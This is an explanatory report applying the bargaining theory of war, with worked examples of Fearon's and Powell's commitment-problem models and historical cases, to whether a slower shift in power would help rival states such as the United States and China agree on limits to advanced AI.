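# Does a slower shift in power make it easier for rival states to agree on limits to AI?

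## Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science on why states fight when they could settle. It starts from the fact that war kills people, destroys cities and factories, and often leaves whatever the two states were quarrelling over worth less than before. If both governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. The explanations for why wars happen anyway bear on the newer question of whether rivals such as the United States and China could agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when one of them expects the other to pull ahead.

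In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how two governments that correctly judge the losses a war would bring could still end up fighting. Later political scientists have worked from his version of the puzzle, which sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while others bear the losses. Fearon found the traditional answer, that no world government exists to stop states from fighting, incomplete. It explains why states are able to use force, but not why they fail to reach a deal that would spare both sides the losses of war.

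### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 100, such as territory. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the stronger state and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the weaker one. The stronger state does better than war under any settlement that gives it more than 60, and the weaker state does better under any settlement that leaves it more than 20. Both therefore prefer peace if the stronger state gets between 60 and 80, and the settlements in this range are called the bargaining range.

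In Fearon's general version the stake is worth 1, state A wins with probability $p$, and war costs the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$. Both prefer peace at any share $x$ for A such that

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The width of the range is the combined cost of war, $c_A + c_B$, or 20 in the example. Relative power (how well one state would do against another in a war, here $p$) determines where the range lies. A stronger state can hold out for a larger share, but its strength alone doesn't make war the better option for both sides. The costs are measured relative to the value of the stake, so two states with little to win from each other face a high cost of war even if neither expects much damage.

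Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. The two governments must recognise that some true probability of victory exists, even if they estimate it differently. They must like half the stake for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. And they must be able to divide the stake. He thought none of these assumptions was especially demanding, though he allowed that Hitler might be an exception to the second.

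### Private information

If a bargaining range almost always exists, then when states fight, something must have kept them from finding it or settling inside it. One obstacle is disagreement about strength. Suppose the stronger state still believes it has a 70% chance of winning, but the weaker state puts its own chance at 60% instead of 30%. The weaker state now expects 50 from war and the stronger state expects 60, so no division of 100 can give both what they expect.

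The two estimates can't both be right, and two rational governments would know it. They could compare what they know and agree on one estimate, but Fearon argues that each has private information about its forces, its plans and its willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that its rival does not prepare.

The 1904 war between Japan and Russia fits this account well. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia was almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because Russian leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.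 Japan had no good way to correct them, because they had no reason to believe a boast and real proof would have given away the plan of attack.

Governments can also agree on the odds of winning but misjudge how much the other side minds the cost of fighting. Suppose that, in the 70% case, the stronger state does not know whether war would cost its rival 5 or 25, and thinks the two equally likely. The weaker state will accept a demand for 75 in either case. It will accept a demand for just under 95 only if its cost is 25; otherwise it will fight, which leaves the stronger state with an expected 60. The larger demand is therefore worth about 77.5 on average, compared with 75 for the smaller one, so a government that maximizes its expected gain will make the larger demand and accept a 50% risk of war. Fearon proved more generally that, under broad conditions, a state that is unsure of its rival's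 costs and does not face very high costs of its own will choose a demand that carries some chance of war.

A state can't learn whether a rival is willing to fight just by asking, since a rival that dreads war has good reason to hide it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that some bluster from St. Petersburg was certain, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. A credible signal is one that a bluffer would hesitate to send, such as mobilising troops, but such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

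More information does not always bring peace, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed to long civil wars, which private information explains poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve. He also pointed to Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to try to satisfy him. As they learned more, they became confident that he wanted more than they would give, and they fought. This can't happen in the standard models of private information, where a state that knows the facts always prefers making a concession to fighting.

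### Promises that will not hold

Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, covers cases in which both governments know the facts. A deal would suit both sides today, but both know that one side will have reason to break it later. Two parties within a country could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but states have no such court. The deal can therefore fail even if neither government is greedy and each understands the other's motives perfectly.

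An advantage in striking first can create this problem. Suppose the stake is worth 100, war costs each state 10, and the stronger state has an 85% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 55% chance if its rival does. Attacking first is then worth 75 to the stronger state and 35 to the weaker one. Those values add up to more than 100, so under any division at least one state would gain from a surprise attack, even though both would prefer a 70–30 division to a war in which they attack at the same time. Fearon doubted that leaders have often faced anything so extreme. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals that will hold, and so make other disputes harder to settle.

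A power shift, meaning an expected change in relative power, can create the problem even when neither state gains by striking first. The rising state, whose relative power is growing, wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest. Once it is stronger, though, it can get more by demanding more, and the declining state will then do better to give way than to fight on worse terms. Both states can foresee this. If the expected loss of power is large enough compared with the cost of war, the declining state prefers to fight now. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no later attack. Before 1914, for instance, Russia might have wished to promise never to use its growing strength to threaten Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans, but Fearon thought such a promise too obviously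 unenforceable to be worth proposing.

These two situations correspond to pre-emptive and preventive war, which people often confuse. A state starts a pre-emptive war to forestall an attack it believes is imminent, and a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, separates them by motive. A pre-emptor doesn't want war but believes it has no choice, while a preventer wants a war soon because it fears a worse one, or worse terms, in the future. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common and cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy, however, knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself.

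Fearon described one more commitment problem, which arises when the disputed object is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, largely because they expected him to use the advantage the islands gave him to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell argues that all three commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

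Fearon's remaining explanation, and the one he found least convincing, is that some stakes can't be divided. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over that throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But governments can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots. He thought that when they refuse such deals, it is usually because of domestic politics and other pressures on leaders rather than the stake itself.

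Powell took the point about drawing lots further. Suppose the stake worth 100 can't be split. A lottery that gives the stronger state a 70% chance of the whole thing is worth 70 to it and 30 to its rival, whereas a war at the same odds is worth 60 and 20. Both sides therefore have a peaceful settlement they prefer to war. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it, which is a commitment problem. Powell concluded that private information and commitment are the only two explanations left. The same reasoning covers governments that like to gamble, since they too would rather have the same odds without the losses of a war.

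### When negotiation should win, and what the models omit

Rational governments should therefore prefer negotiation when four conditions hold. War must be costly. The parties must be able to divide the terms, if necessary with payments or concessions elsewhere. They must know each other's strength and resolve well enough to find a settlement in the range. And each must still have reason to keep its promises later, when relative power may have changed. A power shift most directly strains this last condition, so a treaty that looks fair when signed can still be worthless to the declining state.

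Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon anticipated part of this objection, noting that states always have secrets and never have a world court, so neither fact can explain why some disputes end in war and others do not. The models are more useful for showing how something that varies between cases, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting, makes a bargain easier or harder.

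The models also leave out much of politics. Fearon and Powell mostly treat a state as one actor with one set of aims, although leaders can benefit from a war whose burdens fall on soldiers and taxpayers. Misperception is another gap. A rational government that meets unexpected resistance from a rival should lower its estimate of its own chances of winning, yet Fearon didn't know of a single clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis. Psychology may make preventive war more attractive than the models imply, because people tend to take larger risks when they face losses, as the leaders of a declining state do by definition. Elections may make it less attractive because, as Levy notes, leaders answer for the wars they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor.

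### Where AI comes in

Negotiated restraint, which includes arms control, is an agreement between rivals to limit what they build, deploy or do. Unlike parties dividing territory, these rivals may be bargaining over the very thing that would shift power between them. This can help, because in Fearon's model a rising state may have reason to limit the sources of its new strength, or transfer some of them, to avoid a preventive attack. He read the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. But the Finnish difficulty can also arise here. If a limit on AI weakened one side more than the other, the side it weakened more would have to worry about what its rival would demand next.

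The ideas of an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage make the commitment problem more pressing. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Whether AI could give any state such a lead is an open question, but a government that expected its rival to gain one would face the commitment problem in an extreme form, because the rival would soon have nothing to fear from breaking a promise.

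The pace of AI progress can differ from the pace of a power shift. AI systems could improve very quickly in both countries and leave relative power about where it was. Relative power could also move a long way while AI improves slowly, if only one country turns the improvements into military strength. Bargaining between states depends on the size of the power shift (the total change in relative power) and its pace (the change per unit of time).

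Levy suggests two reasons why the pace of a power shift might matter as well as its size. Leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. A rapid shift also gives the declining state less time to build up its own forces, find allies or reach an accommodation, which makes a military response more likely. He offers both as hypotheses, and both depend on leaders lacking information or time. Powell's claim about large and rapid shifts is stronger, because it applies even to governments that know exactly how power will shift and have already begun to negotiate.

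## How fast is too fast for a bargain

Powell's claim that large and rapid shifts in power cause war does not specify how large and how rapid they must be. Fearon's model of preventive war gives an exact limit on how far relative power can shift between one round of bargaining and the next without causing war. A shift that would cause war if it came all at once can pass peacefully if it is spread over enough rounds, because the rising state can then compensate its rival for each step.

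### What the rising state can pay

In the earlier examples, the states bargained over a single division of the stake. In Fearon's model of preventive war, they divide it again in every period, with no last period. The stake is worth 1 each time, like the yearly revenue of a disputed province. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. A war ends the bargaining, costs the declining state $c$ once, and gives the winner the whole stake from then on. The rising state's chance of winning a war is $q_1$ in the first period and $q_2$ in every later one.

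Both states care less about the future than about the present. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the next period. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same benefit one period after that is worth 0.81. A stake of 1 in every period is worth $1/(1-\delta)$, or 10, in total.

The solution starts from the second period, when power has stopped moving. If the declining state fought then, it would expect

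$$\frac{1-q_2}{1-\delta} - c.$$

The rising state makes the offers, so it gives its rival exactly this much and keeps the rest. It may have promised better terms earlier, but nothing forces it to keep that promise.

In the first period the declining state still has better odds, and war is worth $(1-q_1)/(1-\delta) - c$ to it. If it accepts peace instead, it gets whatever the rising state hands over now, plus the value of its weaker position in the next period, weighted by $\delta$. To prevent a war, the rising state must therefore pay at least

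$$y = \left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-\delta} - c\right] - \delta\left[\frac{1-q_2}{1-\delta} - c\right].$$

Only 1 exists to be divided in the first period, so the rising state can't pay more than that. Writing $y > 1$ and simplifying gives Fearon's condition for war:

$$\delta q_2 - q_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

When this condition holds, the rising state would be willing to compensate its rival for staying at peace, but it can't hand over enough now, and no one would believe a promise to hand over the rest later. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares this to a liquidity constraint, where a borrower will have the money later but can't raise it today. He notes that credit or foreign aid could ease the problem, but a lender would have to be surer of repayment than the declining state is. He also lets the value of the stake vary from period to period, so the rising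 state may be able to offer enough to offset a given shift in a good year but not in a bad one.

### A worked example

The numbers below are this report's own calculations using Fearon's formula. Let $\delta$ be 0.9 and $c$ be 2, so that war inflicts a loss on the declining state equal to a fifth of the stake's total value of 10. The rising state's chance of winning is 0.3 today and will later be 0.7.

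Suppose the whole change comes in one period. War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the declining state. War in the next period would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. To prevent war, the rising state would have to give the declining state the difference, 4.1, this period. But the period has only 1 to divide, so the declining state fights.

If the same change is spread over ten equal steps of 0.04, war is still worth 4.6 to the declining state after the first step, or 4.14 in today's terms. The payment needed in the first period is then 0.86, which the rising state can make. The payments shrink as war becomes worth less to the declining state, falling to 0.50 in the tenth period and 0.10 in every period after the shift is complete. Peace holds throughout, but the declining state gets only the 5 it could have expected from war, while the rising state keeps everything saved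 by avoiding war.

The limit lies between these two cases. If power were not shifting, the rising state would have to leave its rival 0.50 in each period, so it has another 0.50 with which to compensate the rival for a decline. The declining state loses 0.09 in present value for each percentage point that its chance of winning falls, so the extra 0.50 is enough for a first step of about 5.6 points. If the shift takes eight equal steps of 5 points, the rising state must offer 0.95 in the first period, and peace holds. With seven steps, it would have to offer slightly more than the 1 available, so the states fight.

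For any starting balance $q_1$, the largest first step the rising state can pay for is

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,[\,q_1 + c(1-\delta)\,]}{\delta}.$$

The table applies this formula to other values, each time for a total shift of 0.4.

| Case | Largest affordable first step | Equal steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base case ($\delta$ = 0.9, $c$ = 2, starting balance 0.3) | 0.056 | 8 |
| Cheaper war ($c$ = 1) | 0.044 | 9 |
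| Costlier war ($c$ = 3) | 0.067 | 6 |
| More patient states ($\delta$ = 0.95) | 0.021 | 19 |
| More patient states and war still a fifth of total value ($\delta$ = 0.95, $c$ = 4) | 0.026 | 16 |
| Rising state starts weaker (0.1) | 0.033 | 12 |
| Rising state starts stronger (0.5) | 0.078 | 6 |

A costlier war makes fighting less attractive, so the rising state can gain power faster before its rival prefers war to a bargain. If the rising state starts out weak, a slower shift is enough to prevent a bargain, because its rival can already insist on most of the stake and the rising state has little more to offer.

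Patience makes peace harder here, although it usually makes cooperation easier. A patient declining state gives more weight to all the later periods in which it will be weak, and what it could get in a single period is small by comparison. Part of the effect in the table arises because the cost of war stays at 2 while the stake's total value doubles to 20. If the cost doubles too, that part disappears, but the shift still needs twice as many steps as in the base case.

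### What a period stands for

A period in the model is how long an accepted division stands before the stronger side can demand new terms. It could be a budget year or the term of a short treaty. Converting Fearon's condition into years requires choosing how long a period lasts and how heavily governments discount the future over that time. If a period is a year, the shift in the base case must last at least eight years. Nobody has measured these values for a real pair of rivals, so the eight years are only an illustration.

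Negotiating more often does not remove the limit. Suppose the states in the example bargain every six months instead of every year, with the same discounting per year. Each round has about half as much to divide, so the largest shift the rising state can compensate for falls to about 2.7 points per half-year. That is 5.4 points a year, almost the same pace as before. The rising state needs power to shift more slowly relative to the benefits it can hand over during the shift.

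A longer promise can make up for a faster power shift, if it can be enforced. Suppose the jump to 0.7 still comes after one year, but the rising state can bind itself to leave its rival the whole stake for six years. The declining state would then expect about 5.2 from peace and 5 from war, so it would accept. A five-year promise would not be enough. However, the problem exists in the first place because no one can enforce such promises.

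### Powell's general condition

Fearon's limit depends on the assumption that the rising state makes all the offers. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, compared models of coups, civil wars, party politics and war between states, and derived a condition that applies to a much wider class of bargaining procedures. Let $M_R(t)$ and $M_D(t)$ be the values that the rising and the declining state can expect from fighting at time $t$, and let $B$ be the value of all present and future benefits if nobody fights.

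In the next period the rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting then. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore the whole of the current stake, plus all later benefits except the amount it could then take by force. If the declining state can get more than this by fighting now, no peaceful agreement will hold. Powell rearranges the comparison as

$$\delta M_R(t+1) - M_R(t) > B - [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].$$

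The left side is the increase, over one period, in what the rising state can secure by force. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could get by fighting. War follows when the increase is larger than the surplus.

This limit can be far looser than Fearon's. Suppose that war would also cost the rising state 2. When its chance of winning suddenly jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the example, the value it can secure by force rises from 1 to 5. That 5 is worth 4.5 in today's terms, so the gain is 3.5. This is less than the surplus of 10 − (1 + 5) = 4, so Powell's condition does not guarantee war, even though the same jump causes war in Fearon's model. War would be certain under every procedure only if the rising state's chance of winning jumped to at least about 0.76.

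The two results differ because the declining state expects a different share after the shift. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers and takes the whole surplus in every later period. If the declining state made the offers instead, it could keep half the stake even after its chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, and it would rather wait for that than fight. With these numbers, the largest safe jump is about 6 points if the rising state makes the offers and about 46 if the declining state does. For jumps between those sizes, the outcome depends on how the two states share the surplus.

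Any estimate of a safe pace therefore depends on a guess about how the stronger state will bargain later. Anything that reliably left the declining state a share of later gains would partly substitute for a slower shift.

Powell uses the condition to show why first-strike advantages have the same effect as a rival's growth. A state that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack first, so its own prospects worsen as soon as it decides to wait. In the earlier first-strike example, the stronger state could lose 30 of the 100 at stake by waiting, more than the 20 that the two states together would save by avoiding war. Gradual change in their economies or arsenals would not reduce this loss, because it comes from the decision to wait.

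Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, show that even a large and rapid shift of this kind need not cause war. They model war as a series of battles, with chances to negotiate in between. A state can deter a surprise attack if it can credibly threaten to keep fighting long enough to make the attack unprofitable. Deterrence fails when both sides know they will want to settle soon after the fighting starts. They count a shift as rapid if the advantage moves before the states can negotiate. States that can adjust their terms a little at a time may avoid war, but the declining state may then have to make a series of small concessions.

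Fearon's model assumes that the winner of a war never has to bargain again, but of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory. If the declining state expects to bargain with its rival again after the fighting, it gains less from a preventive war than the model assumes, and the rising state may be able to keep the peace with smaller concessions.

Concessions can also shift power, as with the Finnish islands. Fearon later modelled two states that bargain over territory when holding more of it improves the odds of winning a war. In the model, the states never fight if those odds change smoothly. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. But a concession that includes a mountain pass or a river crossing may change the odds abruptly, and then the bargaining can fail.

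In Fearon's version any such jump, however small, leads to war if the states are patient enough. Powell traced this to the assumption that war causes a fixed loss, which becomes negligible next to the value of a long future. When he assumed instead that war destroys a fraction $d$ of all benefits, a jump had to reach at least $d/(1-d)$ to make war certain. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a single concession would have to shift power by at least 25 percentage points. States can therefore trade away a source of power gradually if it can be divided into small enough pieces, but some sources can't be.

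### Size, pace, persistence and predictability

Four properties of a power shift affect whether a bargain can hold, and people who call a shift "fast" or "slow" often don't distinguish between them.

In the example from Fearon's model, a rising state that gains 4 points per period can compensate its rival for a total shift of 20 points or of 60, because the first transfer is 0.86 either way. A shift of less than about 5.6 points is safe however suddenly it comes. The size of a larger shift determines how many periods it must take.

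The speed of the shift determines whether the rising state can compensate its rival, but the average speed can be misleading. In the example, a shift that begins with a jump of 10 points causes war at once, even if power then barely moves for years. A shift that starts slowly and accelerates can cover the full 40 points without war in six periods instead of eight, because as the rising state grows stronger, it needs to leave its rival less and has more to offer as compensation. Progress in weapons or AI affects the calculation only by changing the odds of winning.

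Persistence is how long a shift continues and how long its effects last. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.7 for one period and then returns permanently to 0.3. The declining state can accept giving up the whole stake for that period because it will soon regain its old position. The concession needed beforehand falls from 4.1 to 0.95, which makes peace possible.

A temporary advantage creates a different danger, because the state that holds it may want to use it before it passes. In the example, the rising state would not attack if the cost of war were 2, but with a cost below 1.5 it would attack at its peak, and its rival, foreseeing this, would fight first. Powell finds the same pattern in Fearon's account of long civil wars, where rebels fight while the government is briefly weak because they don't expect it to honour a generous settlement once it recovers. A slow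 shift can also cause war if it continues for long enough, according to *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), which models changes over many periods.

Predictability matters because governments respond to the shift they expect. The mere possibility of a shift can cause a preventive war, but a shift that nobody foresees can't, because the declining state learns of it only after its better odds have gone. Powell's condition accounts for this uncertainty by using the expected change. In the example, suppose the rising state has some chance of jumping from 0.3 to 0.7 in the next period and otherwise stays at 0.3. It can concede enough to prevent an attack only if that chance is no more than about 14%. Above that, the declining state attacks, often to prevent a shift that would not have happened.

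That calculation assumes both governments assign the same probability to the jump. If the declining state thinks the jump is likely and the rising state thinks it is unlikely, the rising state may offer too little, and private information then adds to the commitment problem.

### Smaller steps and more time

People may expect a slower power shift to be safer for either of two reasons. One is that the shift comes in smaller steps, which the rising state can offset with concessions. The other is that diplomats have more time to meet, learn about each other and draft an agreement. Fearon's model supports only the first reason.

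More time to negotiate can postpone a war without preventing it. Suppose both governments learn today that the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.7 in five years. In the model, they divide the stake equally and peacefully for four years. In the fifth year, just before the jump, the declining state faces the same choice as before. It needs 4.1 to accept peace, but only 1 is available, so it fights.

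Extra time doesn't help in this model because the model leaves out what governments would use it for. The two governments already know each other's strength and costs, and they can immediately reach any agreement that will hold. Real governments need months or years to negotiate, and inspectors need time to detect cheating. Governments might also use a delay to find allies or build up their own forces, as Levy suggested, which could make the coming jump smaller. These are good reasons to want more time, but they need evidence beyond Fearon's result. A delay that leaves the eventual jump as large as before gives governments a chance to do something about it, but whether they would take that chance depends on politics, which the condition doesn't cover.

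The limit matters in practice only if relative power sometimes shifts that far in one period. Powell doubted that differences in economic growth produce shifts large enough to cause war this way, though he admitted that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find. He added in a later discussion of commitment problems that states can offset part of a shock by moving resources between civilian and military use. If growth alone is shifting the balance of power, slowing the shift may therefore do little for peace, because it would already be well within the limit.

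His doubt is less reassuring than it may sound, because in the model he had in mind the declining state makes the offers, and that is the case in which a bargain can survive the largest jumps in power. A declining state that expects its rival to dictate terms after the shift could find a much smaller change worth fighting over.

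## Reasons to doubt that slower is safer

Powell doubted that economic growth can move relative power very far between one round of bargaining and the next. But one country can outgrow another for decades, and a declining state may look much further ahead than the next round. If it does, yearly changes that seem harmless can add up to a loss worth fighting to prevent.

### Slow change that lasts

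Colin Krainin made this argument formally in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*. As in Fearon's model, the two governments know all the facts, but in Krainin's the shift in power between them can last any number of periods. He found that a slow shift can cause a preventive war if it persists, and that the war may come only after the shift has begun.

Powell's condition covers only the next period. If power keeps shifting after that, the condition understates what the rising state will eventually be able to demand. Extending it to many periods shows how slow change can lead to war.

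Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 over forty years, one percentage point a year, and each state would lose a tenth of the total value at stake by fighting. War today is worth 60% of that total to the declining state. Next year the rising state could expect only 21% from war, which leaves up to 79% for the declining state, so a one-year-ahead comparison gives no reason for war.

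In forty years, though, the rising state will be able to take 60% of everything from then on. If both governments value each year 1% less than the year before, that claim is worth about 40.1% of the total today. Even if the rising state gave its rival the whole stake every year until then, and afterwards took only what it could get by war, the rival would end up with just 59.9%. The declining state does slightly better by fighting now, whichever state makes the offers. In Fearon's model, where the rising state makes all the offers, governments this patient would fight if power shifted by more than about 0.4 percentage points a year.

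The result depends on how patient the governments are. If they discount each year by 5% instead of 1%, the same future claim is worth less than 8% of the total today, and this test rules out a bargain only if the whole 40-point change comes within seven years. For extremely patient governments, the pace hardly matters. They can't reach a lasting bargain if the total change in the odds is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, which are 20% of the stake here.

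The same test shows why war might come after years of peace. With 5% discounting, suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.26 to 0.30 over ten years and then to 0.7 over the next seven. At the start, the faster rise is too far off to rule out a bargain. By the ninth year, it is close enough that no offer can keep the peace. Several peaceful years at the start of a shift are therefore weak evidence that the two states have found a bargain that will last.

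The best reply is that hardly any government can see forty years ahead. If there were a 50% chance that the rise would stop immediately and permanently, the rising state in the forty-year example could credibly offer its rival up to about 70% of the total, more than the 60% the rival expects from war. Leaders may also care less about the distant future than the model requires, especially if they expect a successor to deal with it. And if each side would lose a fifth of the total by fighting, a 40-point change would not meet this test at any speed.

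Krainin's result is a reason to doubt that a slow shift is safe, but it doesn't show that slowness is harmful. A faster shift of the same size would be no safer, and if the climb in the example took forty-one years instead of forty, the test would no longer rule out a bargain.

### Seeing the weapons programme in time

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that shifts in power large and rapid enough to cause war almost always begin with a government's decision to build new military capabilities, so they doubted that economic growth is the main danger. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, whose economies were growing fast relative to the US economy. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and Washington never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on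 the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have radically changed relations between the two countries.

Weapons take time to build, and a rival that sees the work begin can attack before they are ready. Suppose two states divide a stake of 100, with 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one. The rising state can spend 10 on a weapons programme that would later let it demand 70. A preventive war would be worth 50 to the declining state and 30 to the rising state, or 20 if the rising state had already started to build.

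If the declining state can see the programme, it will attack, because otherwise it would be left with 30. The rising state expects this and doesn't build, because building would leave it with 20 instead of 40. Neither state has to trust a promise about the future, because the threat of attack prevents the power shift that would have made the promise worthless. Debs and Monteiro concluded that when power comes from investments that everyone can see and that take time to pay off, the commitment problem never leads to war.

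Suppose the declining state has to decide whether to attack without knowing if its rival is building. If the rising state never built, the declining state would have no reason to attack, but without the threat of attack, the rising state would gain by building. The only stable outcome is for both states to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the rising state builds a third of the time and the declining state attacks two-thirds of the time. Two out of three attacks hit a state that has built nothing, which Debs and Monteiro call a mistaken war.

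Such mistakes are more common when war is less destructive. If attacking were worth 55 to the declining state instead of 50, the rising state would build only a sixth of the time, and five out of six attacks would be mistaken. In the full model, the declining state also receives signals about what its rival is doing. If those signals are informative enough, the rising state expects to be found out and does not build, and the declining state doesn't feel it has to act on ambiguous evidence. War becomes more likely when the signals are poor.

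The pace of a programme affects how long a rival has to notice it. A slow programme in plain view is easy to deter, but one that resembles civilian research may keep the rival suspicious for years. That suspicion can cause a war even if no weapons programme exists.

Debs and Monteiro interpret the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a mistaken war of this kind. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders doubted that they could detect a weapons programme in time, and Iraq could not commit to never starting one. American leaders also thought that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be much more harmful than a war. In a reply to a critic, Debs and Monteiro added that the United States might have attacked even if it had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, because it could not be sure of detecting a later one.

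The political scientist David Lake objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Bush administration wasn't uncertain, since nearly everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Lake also thought the model left out why Saddam Hussein did so little to correct them. In his account, Saddam kept his programmes ambiguous because Iran and a potentially rebellious Shiite majority at home were watching too. The administration also failed to account for the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, although the model depends on leaders judging such costs correctly. A writer for Washington Monthly asked how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could have been too costly for a country willing to invade and occupy Iraq for nearly a decade.

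William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate, accepted much of Debs and Monteiro's theory but not its account of Iraq. He argued that once 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, Saddam could see that the threat was real and began to cooperate. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later recalled that Iraqi officials had become almost frantic in handing over material. If doubt about the weapons had been the cause of the war, this was the time to negotiate, but Washington invaded anyway. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's account came from his memoirs, and that his reports to the UN had remained ambiguous until the war.

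Lake's objection is harder to answer, because a government that feels certain isn't weighing doubtful signals. The objection makes Iraq a weaker example of the theory, but the general argument remains almost as worrying. The administration's certainty was wrong, and clear, timely evidence might have corrected it if its leaders had been willing to look.

Spaniel also noticed that the declining state can offer its rival enough to keep it from building. In the example, building would leave the rising state with 60 after costs, so an offer of 60 would remove any reason to build. But the declining state would keep only 40, and it would rather fight and get 50. If building cost 25 instead of 10, an offer of 45 would be enough, and the declining state would keep 55. The rising state would be better off too, since it gets only about 33 on average when neither side can predict what the other will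 do.

Inspections can make building more expensive, because they close off the places where a state could build most cheaply and slow the programme down. Building then becomes less attractive, so a promise not to build can be believable even if inspectors can't prove that nothing is hidden. In this case slowness does help, because it adds to the expense of building, regardless of the size of each step.

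Kocher applied the theory to the United States and China and reached a reassuring conclusion. China had had nuclear weapons since 1964, so he saw one main route left to a rapid shift in power, a Chinese navy able to operate around the world. Such a navy would take decades to become effective and would be easy to observe, so he expected the United States to be able to deter China from building it. That conclusion assumes that the United States can credibly threaten to attack a nuclear-armed country, which is much harder than credibly threatening Iraq. It also assumes that the new source of power is as easy to observe as a navy.

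### Slow and murky, or fast and open

AI developers can make large advances in software that no satellite would show. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on what this means for the pace of AI progress. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and open route could be safer than a slow route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outdo people across most kinds of mental work. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger.

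Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm in response because they can't tell whether it means to attack. She blames uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because outsiders can't count datasets, private code or computing clusters the way they count missiles. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work, and their motives may differ from their governments'. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other.

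She expects AGI, once it exists, to make misjudgement less likely. A government could use it to forecast the effects of sanctions, a blockade or a proxy conflict, and how a rival might interpret its actions. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible, so she proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways of testing them and reporting results, without revealing their secrets. If rivals then reached roughly similar forecasts, they would have a shared basis for diplomacy.

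Her argument depends on two assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and the computing power in use, even if the models remain secret. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its abilities may come sooner.

AI has advanced so quickly since September 2025 that a wait of 15 years or more now seems much less likely than when she wrote, though some forecasters still expect one. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That date has not arrived, and his prediction that AI would surpass people in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 was too early. Still, progress has been closer to his timetable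 than to hers.

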